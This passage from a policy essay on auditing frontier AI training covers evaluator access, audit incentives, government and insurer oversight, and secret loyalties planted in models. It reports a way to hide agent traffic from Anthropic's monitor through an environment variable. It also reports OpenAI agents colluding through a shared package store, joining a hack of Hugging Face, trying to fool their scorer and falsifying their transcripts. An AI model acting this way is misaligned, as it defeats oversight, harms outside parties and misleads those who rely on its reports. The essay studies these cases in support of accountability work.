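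An exact record also helps if somebody discovers a loyalty later. The developer can return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, leave out a suspected dataset and train again. If the loyalty disappears, rounding differences can't explain the change. A fine-tuning run of a few days is short enough that the developer could repeat this with one dataset after another until it found the source.

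## Access, trade secrets and security

An auditor who replays part of a training run needs a checkpoint, the data and the code, which are among the most valuable things a developer owns. Even a developer with nothing to hide has reasons to limit access to them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main objections to access and describes how inspectors in banking, nuclear power and other industries deal with similar ones. Most of the objections concern what an auditor might carry away or publish, so they are much weaker as reasons to keep the auditor from seeing the records at all.

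### What a training recipe gives away

A training recipe would help a competitor more than a company's financial accounts would. A competitor who reads the accounts may adjust its prices but can't copy the profits, and listed companies have to publish their accounts anyway. The recipe is closer to a set of instructions. It includes the data mixture, the filters, the reinforcement learning tasks and scoring code, the settings, and the long list of things the developer tried and dropped. A competitor with enough chips could start using it within days and skip most of the failed experiments.

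Much of a training recipe is also short enough to remember. An experienced researcher couldn't memorise a trillion weights, but could easily remember that more mathematics text helped and that a certain reward didn't. A ban on copying files doesn't prevent this. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators on site pick up tacit knowledge, such as how engineers improve their agents or where they think their own systems are weak. Evaluators may also overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment.

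A leaked training recipe could also help an attacker tamper with the next model. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the intruders had to steal engineers' credentials to study the pretraining filters. Leaked auditor's notes on those filters would have made that theft unnecessary.

One compromise is to show the auditor only samples. Charnock and colleagues relay the view of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, that training data of this kind is mainly a concern when shared in bulk. Samples would suit an evaluator checking whether training tasks commonly reward bad behaviour, but they suit an auditor of training integrity badly because they will usually miss a single tampered run. That auditor would do better to read everything on the developer's premises without taking any of it away.

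### Weights, personal data, lawsuits and staff time

Theft of the weights would be worse than a leaked training recipe, because the thief would have the finished model. The risk depends mostly on where the auditor works. Remote evaluators often need credentials that are sent over the internet. Charnock and colleagues note that stolen credentials are among the most common ways into an organisation, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months. An intruder with an evaluator's access might copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor of the kind the audit was meant to detect.

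An auditor can study a model's internals on the developer's own machines, without the weights leaving the developer's premises. Much of an integrity audit doesn't require the weights, because a hash is enough to identify a checkpoint. The auditor also doesn't need to change anything. Inspectors from the European Central Bank get read-only access to a bank's systems, and the same rule would make it much harder to plant a backdoor through an auditor's account.

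Training data and internal messages can contain personal information. Health and statistics bodies, whose records also contain it, let researchers analyse the records in a controlled environment and screen whatever leaves it. A developer could do the same for an auditor, and could also replace each user's name with a random number. The auditor could still see, for example, that the same 40 accounts had rated the same answers highly, which might indicate an organised attempt to influence the model.

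Legal exposure is harder to deal with, because an assessment creates documents that a court can demand. After a data breach at Capital One, an American bank, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. If assessments stay voluntary, developers that accept them take on legal risks that others avoid. Contracts can reduce the risk by requiring the evaluator to tell the developer about any legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

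Charnock and colleagues say that developers will largely have to accept the remaining risk, because an assessment gives assurance only if it can uncover wrongdoing. This seems right, especially for secret loyalties. An executive who had ordered a secret loyalty would have a strong motive to cite legal risk, and an auditor could not easily tell that executive from a cautious lawyer.

The last objection is that outside access takes up staff time. The developer has to vet the evaluators, give them laptops, escort them and answer their questions, though it does much of this for any new employee. Live tests can trigger false alarms unless the developer labels the evaluators' traffic. Unannounced visits might force the developer to pause or change a large training run. Reading records is less disruptive, and evaluators can test saved checkpoints while training continues. The burden may be heavier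 for the evaluators, because few organisations are qualified for this work and they would have to take people off other projects.

### Whether less access would be enough

Developers and auditors usually argue about how deeply the auditor may inspect a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examines whether an auditor can make up for shallow access with more queries or more computing power. If so, a developer could keep more of its secrets and still allow a good audit.

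They trained probes, which here are small neural networks that do the auditor's job, with different amounts of three resources: access *ℓ*, number of queries *n*, and probe size *p*, which stands for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. The next level adds the raw scores or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels add the model's hidden layers, working back from the output towards the input. For each combination, the researchers kept

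*P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*)

the best performance that any of their probe designs achieved. When deep access with few queries gives the same *P* as shallow access with many queries, the auditor can trade one for the other. The researchers tried this on three audit tasks.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
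| Detect whether the developer reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Deeper access, especially to early layers |
| Detect whether a language model is lying | Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to a first hidden layer, with modest gains from queries and probe size |

These results make intuitive sense. An auditor can estimate the gap between two groups better by collecting more answers, because the gap is a difference between averages. In the second task, a developer makes a biased model look fair by switching its responses. For example, the developer might answer a question about one loan applicant with the model's response about another. That response may look normal by itself, but the early layers are closer to the input and so more likely to expose the switch.

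A developer that refuses to give an auditor access to its model's internals could offer more queries instead. This might be a fair exchange in an audit for bias, but not if the auditor suspects the developer of doctoring the answers.

These findings apply only partly to frontier models. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers, and the language models in the third were small by frontier standards. The researchers also trained each probe on labelled examples, such as known lies, whereas an auditor looking for a secret loyalty has no confirmed examples. When the lie detectors were tested on kinds of lies missing from their training data, deeper access did not always help, but a larger probe did. The scores are lower bounds, since someone may invent a better probe.

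More importantly, the experiments did not vary access to training records. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding logs and documentation, which would be valuable. The evidence on loyal models suggests that querying a model is a poor substitute for examining its training records. Lamerton and Roger's scripts found nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name, while their monitor of the training data worked without it.

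### One evaluator at Anthropic, three at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents after the agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

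| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | One from METR | Two from METR, one from Redwood |
| Time on site | Three weeks | Six days over three visits |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour |
| Main limits | A one-off pilot, with no escalation procedure in the public report | No queries to the main model involved, and no direct access to relevant infrastructure data |
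| Publication | METR published its findings in a wider report, which left out some context without marking each omission | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms |

At Anthropic, the evaluator found that changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts) could hide an agent's traffic from the monitoring system. A bug had also left subagents (helpers that an agent starts) unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to spot the environment variable flaw. This is good evidence that evaluators working on site can find problems that remote testing would miss.

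The OpenAI case was much larger. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had given agents hacking exercises in separate test environments, and some were unintentionally impossible. The agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

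Some agents also falsified their own transcripts by running one command while appearing to run another. METR found falsified passages, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An auditor of training would rely on similar transcripts and need to compare them with records the agents could not influence.

The investigators had planned to spend two days on site. When their first two reports raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the datasets and what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. METR had taken "PHASEONE" to be a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

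The investigators were still short of time. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and three people reading for six eight-hour days would have had less than seven minutes for each. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, about what Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 audit to cost.

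The assessment at Anthropic tested how well the company monitored agents at work, and the one at OpenAI excluded earlier incidents from training. Neither was an audit of training integrity, and neither set out to check who had approved a dataset or whether a released model matched its training log. According to The Decoder, METR has called for fuller investigations of such incidents, which would try to trace misbehaviour back to specific reinforcement learning runs and could take weeks or months.

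Charnock and colleagues also want embedded evaluators to examine a random sample of training tasks and test saved checkpoints, because a behaviour can appear during training and leave no visible trace in the final model. For example, at one point in its reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o3 mentioned 2% of the time that it might be in a test, and later it did so more than 20% of the time. This access would give evaluators much of what an integrity audit requires, but their remit would also have to include approvals, access logs and the sources of the data.

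### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to explain things. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack.

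Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property, and the researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

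OpenAI gives a different account in its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believe the researchers. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but expects them to discourage others from speaking.

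Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. But under either account, the dispute would make OpenAI harder to audit. Employees who don't know which conversations with evaluators could get them dismissed will say as little as possible. Charnock and colleagues had already warned that staff might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't see.

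One recommendation is a "safe harbour" for evaluators, a promise by the developer not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Employees need similar protection. The agreement could list what staff may show an evaluator and name someone to settle doubtful cases quickly, and the developer could promise in writing not to punish anyone who follows those rules. Clear rules would also protect the developer, since an employee who broke them could not claim to have misunderstood them.

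OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that the company would admit outside evaluators, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to an ongoing arrangement. OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise. It said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

### Reading everything and taking nothing away

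Other industries already let outsiders read valuable secrets. In American patent cases, the other side's experts may have to read a company's source code on its secured computers, in its lawyers' offices, with every inspection logged and no copies allowed. Before a merger, companies share competitively sensitive information in isolated "clean rooms". European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices. The patent example is especially encouraging for AI developers because the experts work for an opponent.

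In a secure room, the auditor would use the developer's machines, with read-only access to the full declaration and the records behind it. The auditor could leave with an agreed set of notes, and a third party could keep the rest under seal in case anyone later disputed the findings. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over the auditor's notes would undermine the auditor's independence. Logs of the auditor's activity help to catch an auditor who strays outside the agreed scope, but a guilty executive could also use them to learn which dataset the auditor finds suspicious. The board's audit committee should therefore hold the logs when an audit covers senior management.

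Access also has to grow as the auditor learns more. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant any request for relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to share that reason with the evaluator. The auditor could list the refusals in the attestation report. A refusal that left a large gap in the evidence should prevent a clean opinion, as it does in an audit of financial controls.

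An auditor can still remember a training recipe after leaving a secure room, so developers also need vetting and cooling-off periods. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule could keep an evaluator from joining the developer's competitors, and the field changes so quickly that much of what the evaluator knew would probably be obsolete after a year. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strong enough restrictions could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move to a competitor at once.

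Both measures have drawbacks in a field with so few qualified people. A long cooling-off period could discourage the best candidates from becoming evaluators, and vetting could let the developer choose its own auditor. Countries must consent to each nuclear inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends them. An AI developer with an unlimited veto could reject anyone who seemed too good at finding problems. It would be safer to let the developer object only on published grounds, such as a recent job with a competitor, and have somebody outside its management rule on the objection.

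Secure computation could reduce what the auditor has to see. The developer would put its records in a protected environment on secure hardware, and the auditor would send in a program. The program might check all 38 training environments in the sample declaration and return only the number that send the model's reasoning to a scorer. The developer would read the program beforehand to make sure it reveals nothing else, and the auditor would use hashes to confirm that the program ran unchanged on the declared files.

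This works for precise questions that the auditor can write down in advance, but much less well for an investigation, in which each question depends on the last answer. With only a count of messages about PHASEONE, METR would not have learned that it had misunderstood the name. A long series of narrow questions could also reveal the recipe piece by piece, so the developer would want to limit them. Secure computation may be best suited to routine checks of every run, leaving the people in the secure room to study whatever those checks flag.

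### What the public gets to read

OpenAI's agreement with METR let OpenAI redact almost anything that was not already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 for intellectual property reasons. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. OpenAI also removed details such as the length of the transcripts and part of one agent's name.

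The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. This is a useful protection because, if the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important omission, readers would at least have known from the statement that there was one. But it depends on METR's judgement of what is important, and METR could not have overruled OpenAI.

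Charnock and colleagues recommend much narrower redaction rights. The evaluator would keep editorial control and report publicly at least every quarter. The developer could correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Amodei has proposed similar limits, which would allow redactions for security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and other companies' confidential information. Nearly everything about how a developer trains its models could be called commercially sensitive, so someone other than the developer should settle disputes over what qualifies. The evaluator could also say whether an omitted figure would make a reader more or less worried.

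Producing two versions of the report avoids many of these disputes. The full version contains the evidence, and the public version contains the conclusions, the methods and the limits on access. This suits an attestation especially well, because an auditor can state an opinion while revealing very little about how the model was trained. For example, the auditor could publish the finding that every training environment had two approvals and that none gave a scorer access to the model's reasoning, without describing any of the environments. The full report should go to someone outside management, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues suggest both as places to take serious or unresolved concerns.

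They also discuss an exit clause, under which a developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose that the assessment took place. This might persuade a nervous developer to try a first assessment, but it would undermine public attestation, because customers would see opinions only about the developers that passed and would have to guess why the others' findings weren't published. Charnock and colleagues want a guarantee that developers can't block publication.

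Evaluators may find it difficult to win better terms while the developer decides whether to let them in at all. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have the same access as a developer's own safety staff, and they want developers to admit several groups. In the same article, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they are careful about what they say because they want developers to let them back in.

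METR acknowledges a similar pressure. It stands by its conclusions about OpenAI, but says it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions.

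## Who pays the auditor, and who can be trusted to do it

METR took no payment from OpenAI and still worried that its report might discourage future invitations. An auditor that depends on fees has more to lose. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose next year's contract by giving a critical opinion, while a lenient opinion does it no harm unless somebody later discovers the fault. Even without a bribe, the auditor may accept a weak explanation or agree to leave an awkward system out of the audit. A developer can also shop around, so an honest auditor may lose work to a more lenient one.

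The best evidence on how to remove this conflict comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The court also required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify anyone who filed false reports. But the plants still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the readings.

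In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants.

| | Ordinary plants | Plants in the reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, by lottery |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
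| Second measurements | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year |
| Readings the auditor reported as within the legal limit | 83% | About 68% |
| Readings the auditor falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

Staff from engineering colleges took the second measurements, known as back-checks, at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

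Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the reformed rules, so better auditors can't explain the difference between the groups.

The plants also polluted less under the reformed audits. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate the 0.21 figure, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

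Plants near the limit hardly changed. Only the worst polluters had much to fear from a truthful report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases when a plant was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was slightly over.

The researchers introduced the lottery, the pool and the back-checks together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The bonus came later, and reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when it was introduced, which suggests that it helped independently of the other changes. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because without back-checks auditors could take the higher fee and report as before, and without the lottery plants could still look for a lenient auditor. In 2015, Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state, using software so that neither the auditors nor the regulator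 can influence who audits whom.

### From factories to training runs

A similar system for AI would collect fees from developers into a fund, have an outside body assign auditors at random, and pay a second team to repeat part of the work. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But if developers could choose which evaluators the pool paid, evaluators would still have a reason to please them.

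Back-checks would be harder to copy. Two audit teams could inspect the same 60 training runs for approvals and hashes, just as two engineers can measure the same pipe, and a disagreement would expose a careless auditor. But if the first team missed a well-hidden loyalty in a model, the second might miss it too. The body running the lottery would therefore also need to test auditors on cases with known answers, such as unauthorised changes that a red team had planted.

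Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and an auditor might need months to understand one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's books. A developer could receive a randomly chosen auditor for three years, with no power to dismiss it. The auditor would get to know the staff well, which is a risk, but its income wouldn't depend on their goodwill.

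Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and that over a longer period the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant down, and a truthful audit of a model will have less effect if nobody has the power to act on it.

### Rating agencies and Arthur Andersen

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl describes how a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could go to a more compliant one. The agencies were government-certified, but losing a customer hurt them immediately, whereas any penalty for an inaccurate rating was years away.

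Two studies from 2011 that Duflo and colleagues cite support this account. Griffin and Tang found that the team monitoring existing ratings at one agency judged complex securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued them. Strobl and Xia compared ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from one paid by investors, and found a wider gap where the first agency probably had more business at stake.

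The main example of a market punishing an auditor is Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, whose customers deserted it. Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000. Sarbanes-Oxley did not require companies to change auditors regularly, though three former SEC chairmen had supported such a rule, and companies still pay the firms that audit them.

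A regulator of AI auditors would face the same difficulty from the start. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, withdrawing one firm's licence would leave developers with two to choose from.

### The dispute over licensed verifiers

Fathom, a non-profit run by Andrew Freedman, campaigns for "independent verification organisations". Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies that opt in get a trusted mark and clearer legal treatment, which Scholl describes as partial protection from liability. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations.

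Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public cannot know what developers leave out. Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies, and nobody recognized the break-ins until Anthropic reviewed its records months later. No independent body would have found them if Anthropic had kept quiet. Freedman and Hadfield also expect a market for verification to draw engineers and auditors into a profession outside the developers, where little of the expertise exists today.

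Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, had already developed a stricter version with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) expands on a model from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Developers would have to buy services from a licensed private regulator, which could fine them. They could choose and switch regulators, but only for a better price or more efficient service, because every regulator would have to meet the government's targets or risk losing its licence. For self-driving cars, the target might be an accident rate. For biological weapons, an expert group would judge whether a regulator's tests justified high confidence that terrorists could not use a model to help make them. The government might also cap each regulator's share of the market, so that none became too big to shut down.

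Scholl thinks such a market would reward speed and leniency. Verifiers would do the minimum that the government required, because anything more would take their clients' time and money. Buyers often push back against low standards when a failure would hurt them, as a fire would hurt a building's owner. But much of the harm from an AI failure would fall on other people, so some customers may prefer a lightly checked product. He points out that, unlike Hadfield and Clark's regulators, Fathom's verifiers would have only one real penalty, refusing to certify a client, and using it would cut off their own income.

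Supporters can reply that the rating agencies never seriously risked losing their certification, whereas a lenient verifier would. That is a good answer if the government can measure the outcome. Accident data accumulate every day, but a model's secret loyalty may do no visible harm until somebody uses it, and revoking the verifier's licence would then come too late to help. To judge verifiers on training integrity, the government would have to test them with planted tampering, much as the engineering colleges tested Gujarat's auditors. *Regulatory Markets* does propose that governments attack private regulators' procedures to test them.

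Scholl's strongest objection to a lottery is that it removes the competition meant to make verifiers improve. The Gujarat bonuses suggest that the fund could restore competition by giving more pay or more audits to the verifiers that found the most planted cases without raising false alarms. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy, and the developer would have no say in who won. This would mean giving up Hadfield and Clark's free choice of regulator, but that seems worthwhile in audits for hidden loyalties.

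Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the narrower complaint that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires, so a firm might even assess controls it had helped to design. The criticism is sound, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Her remedies are disclosure of conflicts, accreditation and independent quality reviews. They are less convincing, because Gujarat's auditors were also certified and all three remedies leave the client paying the auditor.

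### Government as the auditor

Government auditors don't depend on a developer's fees. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency can test models for hidden behaviour. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 to provide publicly accountable evaluations, and the institute has since tested whether auditors can find faults planted in models. Security agencies also know how foreign intruders work and are used to guarding secrets, which should ease a developer's worries about exposing its training recipe. But *Regulatory Markets* notes that neither country made government tests mandatory for developers. If access is voluntary, a government agency can lose it, just as a private evaluator can.

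Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, warn about relying on a president's own agencies. They accept that these agencies have every reason to look for models that favour a developer or a foreign state, but not for models loyal to the executive itself. The agencies' evaluations are classified, so outsiders can't see whether they looked for that loyalty.

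The administration can also pressure developers. The Pentagon signed agreements with four of them in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. That is less than 5% of Anthropic's revenue for the year, so the government's power to license chip exports or bring antitrust cases may matter more. Dillingham and colleagues add that a developer might bias its models without being asked, in the hope of a contract or faster approval. As a precedent, they cite the Biden administration's efforts to get social media companies to remove posts. An appeals court ruled that these efforts were unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling for lack of standing, without deciding whether they were unconstitutional.

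Government testing is still useful. A search by CAISI for a foreign backdoor is well worth having, but a finding by the same agency that a model has no loyalty to the president would deserve much less weight.

### Congress, several auditors and other countries

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised it. The team would have legal authority to test the models the government uses and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. In the meantime, independent researchers could test the commercial models, since many officials use the same ones as everybody else. Regular testing might also help developers resist pressure to build in a hidden objective, because they could reply that outsiders would detect it.

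A congressional team could not credibly check how a model was trained at present, since most outsiders can only question the model. The team would need a right to see training data and approval records as well. It would also need protection from Congress itself, because the majority might not want a test if the president's party controlled both chambers. The minority party should therefore be able to request a test and see the result.

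Using several auditors reduces dependence on any one of them. If three auditors each had an independent 30% chance of finding a loyalty, the chance that at least one found it would be about 66%. The gain would be much smaller if all three relied on the same doctored logs, and it might disappear if the developer could drop the most critical auditor. Siegel-Singh, in the Jefferson Public Radio article, wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. For training records, that would probably mean letting a second team into the secure room.

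A foreign auditor would have little reason to protect an American president. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, suggests that mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic influence to persuade the largest developers to follow such guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expects that an international system will be very hard to create before the United States has its own.

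Foreign governments are also among the most likely attackers, and the US government would be very unlikely to let one take training records out of the country. A joint British and American team working on the developer's premises would be easier to accept. Each side would have good reason to check whether the model was loyal to an official from the other country.

### Who could do the work

Freedman and Hadfield say that METR, Apollo Research, the biosecurity group SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the large audit firms already have much of the expertise, so technical talent is not what is missing. Kahn (2026), however, writes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that few people have the necessary mix of technical and governance knowledge, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers.

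The two views are partly about different jobs. Many firms could check whether a second person approved a dataset, and several organisations can test a finished model. Far fewer people could read the reward code for a frontier training run and notice a condition that shouldn't be there. Most of those people probably learned how while working at an AI developer.

Several prominent people in AI auditing used to work at OpenAI. They include Beth Barnes, who founded METR; Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre from which METR emerged and joined the leadership of the US government's AI safety institute in 2024; and Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, who spent seven years at OpenAI. Former employees know where to look for problems, but some will be auditing old friends, and any who kept shares in a former employer would have a direct financial conflict.

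Little of this work has been done so far. The outside evaluators' visits to Anthropic and OpenAI totaled about 33 person-days. In January 2026, Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which develops audit standards and policy but doesn't carry out audits. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were roughly 2,000 times AVERI's planned annual budget of $6.5 million.

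AVERI's funders include Fathom, Geoff Ralston (a former president of Y Combinator), the AI Underwriting Company (an insurance business), and the philanthropic organisations Coefficient Giving and Halcyon Futures. Current and former employees of frontier developers have also donated, but no executives have. AVERI's income comes from many sources, but several donors have a commercial or political interest in audits becoming normal.

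To get round the shortage of people, Brundage proposes mixed teams, with members from an audit firm, a computer security testing company, an AI safety non-profit and perhaps a university. The total number of auditors could be small at first. If six developers each needed eight auditors for half the year, and back-check teams repeated a fifth of the work, the audits would take about 29 full-time people. At AVERI's planned cost per employee, they would cost around $13 million a year. Even if competition with developers' salaries made them five times as expensive, the total would be about half a percent of what Anthropic alone spent in 2025, which a shared fund could easily afford. It would be much harder to find 29 people who understand a frontier training run, have no stake in any developer and can pass every developer's vetting.

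## Insurers as inspectors

An insurer might lose money if auditors missed a tampered model, because it pays when something goes wrong. A shared fund could afford 29 auditors but would lose nothing if they missed one. Brundage expects insurers to do a lot to spread AI audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Insurers could refuse to cover a developer, or a business that relies heavily on AI, unless it has had an independent evaluation.

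Insurance on its own can make people less careful because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making customers pay part of any loss, setting conditions, inspecting, charging more for worse risks and rejecting claims from customers who broke the conditions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these measures make an activity safer than it would be without insurance. It cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer still.

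Nuclear insurers are a closer precedent for AI than car insurers because they have very few accidents to learn from, whereas car insurers have a huge number.

### Engineers in the power station

Private companies were slow to invest in nuclear power, and at first no insurer would cover a plant. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. As *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes it, the law made reactor operators strictly liable, meaning they pay for an accident even if they were not careless. Private insurers shared the risk, with the federal government as a backstop. The law capped liability at the most insurance the industry could buy, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

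American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) runs the pool through which insurers provide this cover. Its nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants and give each one an Engineering Rating Factor, which affects its premium. A plant with worse engineering therefore pays more every year, even if it never has an accident.

Several conditions made this possible. Operators had to buy the cover. ANI insures a small number of very large risks, so a detailed inspection of each is worth the expense. Its monopoly on some of the compulsory cover also means that no rival can wait for ANI to make a plant safer and then offer the operator a lower price. And although meltdowns are rare, engineers know a lot about what causes them, so an inspector has something definite to look for. (It is hard to say how much safety the insurers added, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants.)

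Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. An insurer can save money by preventing harm, but also by making it harder to prove that its customer was at fault. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hire lawyers who bury damning information. An insurer of AI developers might similarly advise them to keep fewer of the training records that auditors need. Strict liability removes much of this incentive, because the developer would have to pay whether or not the records showed carelessness.

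### What a developer can buy

In 2026, AI developers hold the usual corporate policies, and many AI losses still fall under them because the wording doesn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Policies written for AI are small. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

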